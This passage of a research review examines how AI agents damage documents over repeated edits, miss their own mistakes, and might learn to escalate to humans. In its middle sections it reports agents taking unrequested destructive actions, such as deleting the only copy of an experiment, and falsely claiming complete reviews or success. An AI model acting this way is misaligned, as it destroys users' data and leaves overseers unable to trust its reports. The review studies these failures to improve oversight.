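Over 20 edits, scores fell by an average of 25% for the best three models and 50% across all 19. A 25% drop in score doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly.

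The models had little chance to voice doubt. In the main experiment, they received documents and an instruction, returned edited files, and were scored only on those files. Laban and colleagues also tested four models with tools for reading and writing files and running code. These agents ended their work with a "finish" command that carried no message, and the software rejected the command until the agent had written something. An agent that thought an edit was unsafe therefore had no accepted way to stop and say so. The benchmark measures how much damage models do, but it can't show whether they noticed it.

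During later edits, models could not notice some of the damage, because each edit was a new session with no memory of earlier ones. A model could not detect that an amount had changed three edits before unless the document contradicted itself. In the round trips with the lowest scores, earlier damage had made about 8% of the edits impossible. In those cases the model had a clue that something was wrong, and asking the user would have been well justified.

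A side experiment suggests that models would miss much of the damage even if they checked for it. When GPT-5.4 rated how closely edited documents matched the originals, its ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.63, and at only 0.47 when the two documents were similar in length. It tended to rate damaged documents too highly. The correlation isn't an exact measure of missed errors, because some of the disagreement may be about which changes matter most.

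People may also struggle to spot the damage. For the two Claude 4.6 models, missing content accounted for 22% to 27% of the loss, and the rest came from content that was present but wrong. A document's owner can notice that it has become shorter, but probably won't notice a changed figure if the length looks normal.

### Why an average loss per edit misleads

If a model loses the same fraction $r$ at every edit and 75% of the score remains after 20, then

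$$(1-r)^{20} = 0.75, \quad \text{so} \quad r = 1 - 0.75^{1/20} \approx 0.014.$$

Most of the 1.4% loss per edit came from a few very bad round trips, rather than from a steady series of errors each too small to justify interrupting someone. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure, and these failures caused 81% to 86% of the damage done by the best three models.

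Critical failures lowered Gemini's score by an average of 19.2 points across all runs. But 62% of runs had no critical failure, so the other 38% lost an average of about 50 points to them. A user who hands over a long series of edits will therefore probably get back either a document with minor damage or one that has lost about half its score.

This pattern suits escalation if an agent can recognise the dangerous edits. If the risk were the same in each of the ten round trips, a 38% chance of at least one critical failure would mean a risk of about 4.7% per round trip. An agent that knew which round trips would have a critical failure could prevent all of these failures by asking for help on roughly one round trip in 21.

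The best three models lost an average of 4.9 points over the first two edits but only 0.6 over the last two. One reason is that most documents had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so the tasks began to repeat, and repeated tasks do less harm. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 scored 87% after repeating one pair of edits ten times, compared with 67% after varied edits. Twenty different tasks might therefore do more damage than the main results show.

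Performance on a short trial also poorly predicts performance on a long task. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 scored 48 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with simplified tools, and says that commercial products can reduce the damage by checking the work. That is plausible, but the note gives no figures for how much such checks help. The newest model tested dates from March 2026. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in the previous 16 months, so current models probably do better.

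### Whether agents notice their first mistake

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 agent attempts at software engineering, command-line tasks (which they call computer use) and biological data analysis. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each attempt, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if the agent made a decision that changed something, was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from a solution.

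A language model then read the agent's later reasoning and recorded whether the agent ever acknowledged the mistake. This comes closer to separating mistakes the agent noticed but did not report from those it did not notice, because an agent that writes about its mistake has certainly noticed it. An agent may also notice a mistake without writing about it, so some mistakes recorded as "missed" may have been noticed.

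While reasoning, the agents missed 76% of first mistakes in software engineering but still solved 72% of these tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this success to feedback from tests and error messages. On the command line, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. In the scientific work, they mostly missed their mistakes and failed to fix them, but this result is much less certain because only 38 of the 102 attempts contained a mistake.

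The table combines the published rates into a rough estimate of what happened in every 100 attempts with a first mistake. Its miss rate of about 25% for command-line tasks comes from removing the coding attempts from the overall rate of 38.5%.

| Outcome | Software engineering | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the mistake but solved the task | 55 | 4 |
| Missed the mistake and failed | 21 | 21 |
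| Noticed the mistake and solved the task | 17 | 14 |
| Noticed the mistake and failed | 7 | 61 |

By this estimate, unnoticed mistakes led to failure about equally often in both kinds of work. The large difference is in the last row. In most of the command-line attempts with a mistake, the agent knew something had gone wrong and could not fix it, which is when it should ask for help. A better estimate of its chances of success would help little in those attempts if the agent had no way to hand over the task, or had one and didn't use it.

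Noticing a mistake barely affected whether an agent recovered. Agents solved 76% of software engineering tasks whether or not they had noticed a mistake. They solved 18% of command-line tasks when they had noticed one and 16% when they hadn't. The two software engineering rates can't average to the 72% above, so that comparison presumably leaves out some attempts.

Feedback is a reasonable explanation, but nobody removed the tests to see whether recovery fell. Command-line agents also see error messages, and their tasks may have made recovery harder. Rahman and colleagues call the differences between fields and the results on noticing errors "directional". Most of the attempts came from models released in 2025.

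Agents were much more likely to make a mistake right after another mistake. On the command line, 5.3% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 58.1% after a wrong one. In software engineering, the figures were 3.0% and 40.4%. About 11% of all command-line steps were wrong. If those errors were independent, only about 10% of 20-step attempts would contain no mistake, but with a 5.3% risk after each correct step, about 34% would. As with the documents, the average error rate doesn't show that some attempts are clean and others are very bad. Some of the clustering may come from hard tasks that produce many unrelated errors, so it doesn't prove that each mistake caused the next.

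In about 84% of failed coding and command-line attempts, the last step was correct when judged by itself. A person who checked only that step would usually have found no error.

### Unsafe actions that agents took without comment

An agent can also do serious harm while completing its task. In one attempt that the benchmark scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

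Rahman and colleagues had a language model search all the attempts for unsafe actions, and it found 65. The agents took 97% of them without acknowledging any risk. None of the actions was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

These actions were rare, averaging no more than one per 39 attempts, and their exact number is uncertain. Two language models gave different counts of successful attempts that included an irreversible, destructive action (3 and 14). The audit also relied on what the agents wrote, so it could have missed risks that an agent recognised but did not mention.

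An accurate estimate of its chance of success would not have stopped the agent from deleting the experiment. The agent needed disk space and was probably right that deleting a large directory would help it finish. It misjudged the possible harm. If losing the directory is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, the agent should delete it without asking only if the chance that nobody needs it is above the threshold $1 - c_l/c_w$, which is 99.9%. An agent that considers only whether it will finish the task can take this kind of risk even if it is well calibrated.

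### What agents claim about work that nothing checks

Tests can catch some of the coding mistakes that an agent doesn't notice. But when an agent reviews a set of documents and skips one, no test fails, so the user's only warning would be the agent's own report.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how reliable agents' reports of their own work are. They asked agents to review every file in five collections, including mathematical proofs and the code of a payments service. Each collection fitted within the models' context windows. Unlike in DELEGATE-52, the researchers also asked the agents to report how they had covered the material, which gave the agents a clear opportunity to admit any gaps.

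The researchers compared these reports with the record of what each agent had read. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. The last three columns of the table cover only the incomplete runs.

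| Model | Runs with unread files | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |

An agent's claim to have read everything was weak evidence that it had. Agents made this claim falsely 409 times, and they read at least part of every file in 366 runs. Even if they claimed a complete review in all 366, only 47% of their claims would have been true. Agents that made false claims also missed deliberately planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

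The agents didn't have to estimate anything to get this right, because their own records showed which files they had opened. But the study doesn't show whether an agent knew about the gap and hid it or never compared its record with the list of files. Neglect is plausible, since an unread file produces no error message and agents in *Failure-Transparent Agents* made almost no false claims under neutral prompts. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

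Some agents also gave part of the work to subagents, which report back to the main agent. A main agent could then repeat a subagent's false claim without detecting the error. This can't explain all the false claims, because Claude Opus 5 apparently doesn't use subagents unless asked and still claimed a complete review in most of its incomplete runs. In a separate experiment, requiring agents to use subagents led them to cover more files, but most of the reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

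AI developers also check for this behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the problems found in coding work. They also cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.6% of the cases of misaligned behaviour. But *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that Tang and colleagues identified such reports when developers corrected the agent or objected. The figure therefore omits the errors most relevant here, which are those that nobody caught.

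Having another model check an agent's work may not catch the failures that the agent doesn't report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Agents that explicitly signalled completion falsely signalled success in 75.8% of their failures. Language models that judged the attempts distinguished real successes from false ones with an AUROC of at most 0.54, barely better than guessing. False success was also more common on easier tasks, where agents declared themselves done after very little exploration, so a user who checks only the difficult work could miss many of these failures.

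## Ways to make escalation follow the risk of failure

The model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned on cost calculations decided well when the prompt stated its accuracy, but made up an accuracy figure when the prompt gave none. An agent needs an accuracy estimate that reflects how often it fails. Prompting an agent to find bugs lowers its estimate by an arbitrary amount, and Trinh and colleagues' reward for good questions covers only missing facts. Other methods fit the estimate to a record of past attempts.

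### Training the agent to state its chances

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent to give, with each action, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The agent did household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task. After an attempt ended, each confidence $c$ from it earned a reward based on the outcome $Y$ (1 for success, 0 for failure):

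$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2.$$

This is one minus the Brier score of a single prediction. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 1 - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when $c = p$, so the agent gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. With a true chance of 20%, the average reward is 0.84 for stating 20%, 0.75 for stating 50% and 0.35 for stating 90%. With the similar reward $1 - |c - Y|$, an agent with a true chance of 20% would get the highest average reward by stating 0%.

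Hathidara tried four versions of this reward. The calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of the steps came from successful attempts, because failing attempts ran longer. Hathidara points out that much of the improvement therefore came from learning that most steps belong to failures. An agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, at best slightly better than that.

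(One version also paid a small bonus for confidence near 50%, to keep the agent away from 0% and 100%. With the bonus, the best-paid answer at a true chance of $p$ is $(p+0.2)/1.4$, or about 18% at the average rate of 5.7%. That agent's mean confidence was 16%, so the bonus probably caused most of its remaining calibration error.)

The next table covers the first three steps of each attempt, when escalating would save the most work. The control agent earned a reward for writing its confidence in the right format, whatever number it gave.

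| Measure | Untrained | Format only | Trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all pairs of steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| AUROC between tasks | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| AUROC within tasks | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Success rate on the half of tasks with the highest confidence | 36% | 35% | 35% to 36% |

The agent learned more about which tasks it would fail than about which attempts at a task would fail. No version met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance for within-task improvement. The last row is discouraging for escalation, because handing over the less promising half of the tasks would have worked just as well with the untrained agent.

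Training did help the agent tell tasks apart earlier. In a small test where it always chose the most probable token, the untrained agent gave an estimate of exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. Training raised the first-step AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, so a trained agent could hand over some hard tasks before receiving any feedback.

In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07 on the tasks that allowed a paired comparison. But it was only 0.51 after training, compared with 0.52 for the format-only control, so the rise is weak evidence that the agent learned to recognise failing attempts.

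Hathidara also trained on recorded attempts and compared the resulting confidence with a simple rule that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Environment | AUROC of trained confidence | AUROC of step number and output length |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop (simulated shopping) | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The simple rule did better in two of the three environments. Trained confidence still had some predictive value after removing what these two features predicted, with AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81. Using the step number is legitimate because it is available to a live agent, but a counter can supply it without any training. Over the first three steps of the live household tasks, however, the counter did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50.

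### Fitting a predictor to token probabilities

A separate predictor can estimate an agent's chance of success without changing the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes one such method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which Mammen and colleagues used as a baseline for their probes. It uses logistic regression to estimate the chance of success from 48 features. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, confidence at the first and last steps, and the length of the attempt.

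Zhang and colleagues chose this simple model because finished attempts with known outcomes are expensive to collect. With 100 to 400 labelled attempts on SimpleQA, it made smaller and more consistent errors than neural networks did. The next table compares the agent's stated confidence with the version of the method that drops the least useful features.

| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, predictor | AUROC, stated | AUROC, predictor |
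|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the predictor was almost perfectly calibrated but could barely rank the attempts by how likely they were to succeed. As in Hathidara's study, most of the gain there came from correcting the overall level of confidence.

The transfer tests show even more clearly that a predictor can rank attempts usefully while its probabilities are far off. A predictor trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, ranked attempts at Humanity's Last Exam as well as one trained on that exam, with an AUROC of 0.64 for both. But its calibration error was 0.50, compared with 0.03 for the other. Applying a 75% threshold to its predictions on the new questions would therefore give badly wrong decisions, even though the ranking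 was usable. Platt scaling on a modest number of outcomes from the new questions could probably correct the probabilities. Moving from SimpleQA to GPQA also damaged the ranking, which rescaling can't fix. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.71 for a predictor trained on GPQA.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a general predictor on seven datasets and applied it to GAIA. It had the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared, 0.12, and they see it as a possible reliability layer for any agent. But its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. The predictor uses features of the last step, so in this form it can be used to hold back a finished answer but not to interrupt an attempt. The main experiments measured how good the predictions were and didn't use them to trigger a handover.

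### Checking an action before it runs

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, MICE, for estimating whether a tool call is correct before the agent runs it. Normally, only the output of a model's last layer is turned into words. MICE also decodes the words that each earlier layer would have produced and measures how similar they are to the final call. The rationale is that a call that took shape gradually may be more trustworthy than one that changed in the last few layers. A classifier combines these similarities with the probability the model gave to the call. Subramani and colleagues tested MICE on three small Llama 3 models, which have 28 or 32 layers.

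The agent runs the call if the estimate is above a threshold and otherwise skips it. The points and threshold are the same as in the scoring rule for question answering, with a skipped call counting as an abstention. With Llama 3 8B and a penalty of 9, using the raw token probability as the estimate lost an average of 0.32 points per request. Rescaling that probability to match past outcomes brought the average to zero, the same as always skipping. The best version of MICE averaged 0.02 points. At a penalty of 1, it averaged 0.10, while the rescaled probabilities averaged at most 0.03.

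These gains are small. About 42% of the model's calls appear to have been correct, judging from the results at a very low penalty, where running every call is close to optimal. A perfect estimator would therefore score about 0.42 at any penalty. MICE scored roughly a quarter of that at a penalty of 1 and a twentieth at a penalty of 9. For tools missing from the training data, it did no better than the rescaled probabilities. It also needs access to the model's hidden layers, which rules out most of the strongest models.

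*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, the critic, to estimate before each action whether the action will help with the task. After the attempt, another model reads the whole record and votes several times on whether each action helped. The system stores these verdicts and, when a similar action comes up, shows the critic past examples that helped and others that didn't. The method needs neither hidden layers nor human labels. On web, phone and command-line tasks, it gave the best calibration and ranking in all nine combinations of benchmark and critic, and it cut calibration error by up to 54% relative to the best alternative that needed no training.

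The lessons come from a model's verdicts, which can be wrong. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, models that judged finished attempts could barely distinguish real successes from false ones. If the judge mistakes a harmful action for a helpful one, the critic will later receive that error as evidence. Zeng and colleagues scored the critic against the benchmarks' own step labels, so the improvement on those tasks doesn't depend on the judge being right, but it might be much smaller where failures are hard to see. The critic also estimates only whether one step is productive, not whether the whole task will succeed.

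### Sending moderation decisions to people

Content moderation is simpler than most agent work, but the economics of escalation are easier to measure there because each decision has a review cost. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, had models judge whether texts and videos fell into categories such as hate or violence. A model could answer yes, no, inconclusive evidence or inconclusive policy. A small linear model then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Its inputs were the probabilities of the possible answers, the stated confidence, and whether the chosen answer was an inconclusive one. The study counted an answer as going to a human reviewer if the estimate was below a threshold.

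The next table gives results for GPT-4o mini on about 900 text cases, of which it got 135 wrong. The numbers of errors caught and the last column are estimates based on the published scores and cost ratio, and the costs could be off by about $10.

| Rule | Escalated | Errors caught | Published cost | Cost counting each error once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every verdict | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
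| Escalate when the two most probable answers are close | 331 | about 113 | $132 | about $220 |
| Trained predictor | 148 | about 100 | $38 | about $120 |

The tracking is very good. The predictor escalated about 74% of the wrong verdicts and only 6% of the right ones.

The cost saving is much less convincing. Bachar and colleagues report a reduction of 71%, from $132 to $38, but their formula counts the saving from every caught error twice. A missed error costs $0.94 and a review about $0.60, so a caught error should cost only the review. The formula also subtracts the $0.94 that the error would have cost, although the total for missed errors already leaves that amount out. With each saving counted once, the predictor is still about 45% cheaper than the simpler rule, but hardly cheaper than having no reviewers. On the video dataset, the corrected cost for GPT-4o mini is about $55, compared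 with $42 for trusting every verdict.

The problem seems to be the threshold, not the predictor. If a review costs 64% as much as an error, it is worthwhile only when the verdict has less than a 36% chance of being right ($1 - 0.64$). Counting caught errors twice raises that threshold to 68%. Bachar and colleagues searched for the threshold with the lowest cost under their formula and found it near 50%, so the system requested many reviews that weren't worth their cost. A lower threshold might produce a real saving from the same estimates.

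Even the corrected figures are calculated as if reviewers never make mistakes, and they come from applying the rule to labelled data instead of a live review queue. Results also varied between models. On the videos, the predictor brought little or no benefit for Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.2 11B, even when calculated with the published formula.

### Deciding when to stop

When a predictor updates during the work, the agent also has to decide whether to escalate now or wait for more evidence. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) works out this decision for a small model that can hand its unfinished answer to a larger one after any token.

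The small model starts with a belief $B_0$, its usual success rate. Each token brings new evidence $e_t$, such as how evenly the probability was spread over possible next tokens. If that evidence has probability $f_1(e_t)$ in right answers and $f_0(e_t)$ in wrong ones, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{B_t}{1-B_t} = \frac{B_{t-1}}{1-B_{t-1}} \cdot \frac{f_1(e_t)}{f_0(e_t)}.$$

Suppose the belief that the answer is right starts at 60%, or odds of 1.5. If the next token brings evidence three times as common in wrong answers as in right ones, the odds fall to 0.5 and the belief to 33%. A second token like that lowers the belief to 14%. The frequencies come from past answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

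Now let $q$ be the chance that the larger model gets the answer right, $\gamma$ the cost of handing over, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer and $\kappa$ the cost of each further token, out of $T$ in total. Escalating costs $\gamma + (1-q)L$ on average, and finishing the answer costs $(T-t)\kappa + (1-B_t)L$. Escalating is cheaper when

$$B_t < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}.$$

With a perfect helper and no tokens left to write, this formula gives the basic threshold $1 - c_l/c_w$. It compares escalating now with never escalating, but the model could also wait. To include that option, Shaikh starts from the last token, where the threshold is known, and works backwards. At each earlier token, he compares the cost of escalating now with the expected cost of writing one more token and then deciding.

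The two rules can give very different results. In Shaikh's simulation, an answer had 40 tokens at a cost of 0.002 each, with $q = 0.9$, $\gamma = 0.15$ and $L = 1$. The simple rule had a threshold of 0.83 at the first token, well above the starting belief of 0.60, so it escalated 62% of questions after one token. Because waiting added so little cost, the full calculation's threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last token, when it rose to 0.75. The full calculation reached an accuracy of 96.0% at a cost of 0.111 per question, compared with 93.4% and 0.129 for the simple rule.

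The simulated evidence followed the assumed distributions exactly, so these figures are a test of the mathematics, not of language models. The results were more worrying when that assumption was broken by having 30% of the wrong answers produce evidence typical of right ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37% even though the system needed more help.

Shaikh then ran a test with real models on 257 short Python tasks. The small model had 1.5 billion parameters and solved 62.3% alone, while the larger one had 7 billion and solved 80.9%. Shaikh used a fixed threshold and estimated the belief with a logistic regression on running averages, so the test did not cover the update formula or the calculation of when to wait.

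Escalating 37% of the tasks gave 74.7% accuracy. Escalating the same share at random would give about 69%, and escalating exactly the tasks the small model failed would give about 83%. Using the belief to choose tasks therefore gave around two fifths of the possible gain over random escalation. No rule could have done better than 83.3%, because the larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks the small one failed.

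On average, the handover came 29% of the way through the answer. The system wrote 2% fewer tokens than the small model working alone, whereas waiting for each answer to finish before deciding took 41% more tokens for about the same accuracy. These figures count all tokens equally, although a token from the larger model takes several times as much computation. In web research, Li and colleagues had more success retrying when final confidence was low than intervening midway. Shaikh's belief estimate also became more accurate with time, as its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.76, but stopping early saved enough tokens to make up for the weaker evidence.

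### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Unlike these thresholds, conformal prediction provides a guarantee about how often the agent will be wrong. It turns the agent's estimates into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

Suppose an agent gives a probability to each possible reading of a request, and someone has marked the right reading for 99 past requests. To cover the right reading 90% of the time, the agent uses a cutoff equal to the 90th highest of the probabilities it gave to those 99 right readings. If the cutoff is 0.15, the agent keeps every reading of a new request that has a probability of at least 0.15. If "the Thursday meeting" could be the one at ten (0.70) or the one at three (0.25), both readings stay and the agent asks. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.04, only the first stays and the agent acts on it.

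The guarantee holds if the new request comes from the same source as the old ones. The probability the agent gives to the right reading is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of ranking in the top 90, which puts the right reading in the set. This is true even if the agent's probabilities are badly calibrated.

KnowNo, a 2023 system for robots that take their plans from a language model, applied this rule to physical tasks. The robot acted if only one action remained in the set and asked a person if several did.

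The guarantee applies to all requests taken together, not to the subset on which the agent acts without asking. Suppose that out of 100 requests, the agent keeps two readings for 60, one of which is always right, and a single reading for the other 40, which is wrong in ten cases. The sets contain the right reading 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but the agent is wrong on a quarter of the requests it handles without asking. The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of questions. An agent that gives every reading the same probability will keep them all and always ask.

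A change in the mix of tasks can also break it. Suppose the sets contain the right reading for 98% of easy requests and 58% of hard ones. If 80% of requests are easy, the overall rate is $0.8 \times 0.98 + 0.2 \times 0.58$, or 90%. If half the requests become hard, the rate falls to 78%, even though the agent hasn't changed. A new model or prompt can have the same effect. Long tasks are also a problem, because each step depends on the agent's earlier actions and so doesn't come from the same source as the calibration cases. Treating each whole task as one case avoids this, but then every labelled case requires a full attempt at the task.

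Conformal methods don't need access to probabilities. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) asks a model the same question about ten times and ranks its answers by how often they occur. A person then checks the most common answer to each of 50 to 100 questions. If $k$ of $n$ are right, the model's "reliability level" is $k/(n+1)$. GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on GSM8K, and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano reached 66.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

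The reliability level can help someone decide whether to use a model for a type of question, but it doesn't identify which questions to escalate. Mouzouni describes it as a guaranteed lower bound on how often the most common answer will be right. That holds on average across samples, but the level from a single sample can easily be too high. If the true rate is 90% and a person checks 50 answers, the reliability level will be above 90% about 43% of the time. The lower end of a confidence interval would be a safer minimum.

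### What the methods need and how researchers tested them

| Method | Labelled outcomes | Access to the model | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence trained on outcomes | About 2,900 attempts, scored by the simulator | Must train the model | Prediction, and success rates among the most confident steps |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | Hundreds of finished attempts | Token probabilities | Prediction |
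| MICE | 1,500 tool calls | Hidden layers | Points from running or skipping recorded calls |
| Critic Experience Bank | None, but relies on a model's verdicts | Text only | Prediction for single steps |
| Moderation routing | About 800 videos or 3,500 text cases | Token probabilities | Review costs calculated from labelled cases |
| Bayesian self-escalation | 257 coding answers | Token probabilities during writing | Handovers to a larger model, using recorded answers |
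| Conformal reliability level | 50 to 100 checked answers | Text only | Single questions |

No agent in these tests handed live work to a person. The moderation study comes closest, but it represents reviewers only as a cost in a formula. A live test would have to account for the time people take to understand an unfinished task and the mistakes they make.

Live use also makes labels harder to collect. A person's decision on an escalated case shows whether the agent would have been right, but mistakes the agent makes when acting alone may go unnoticed, as they did with the unread files that agents claimed to have reviewed. A predictor retrained only on escalated cases would never learn about the failures it missed. People could supply the missing labels by checking a small random sample of the work that the agent did not escalate, which would also show when a change in the tasks had made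 the old threshold wrong.
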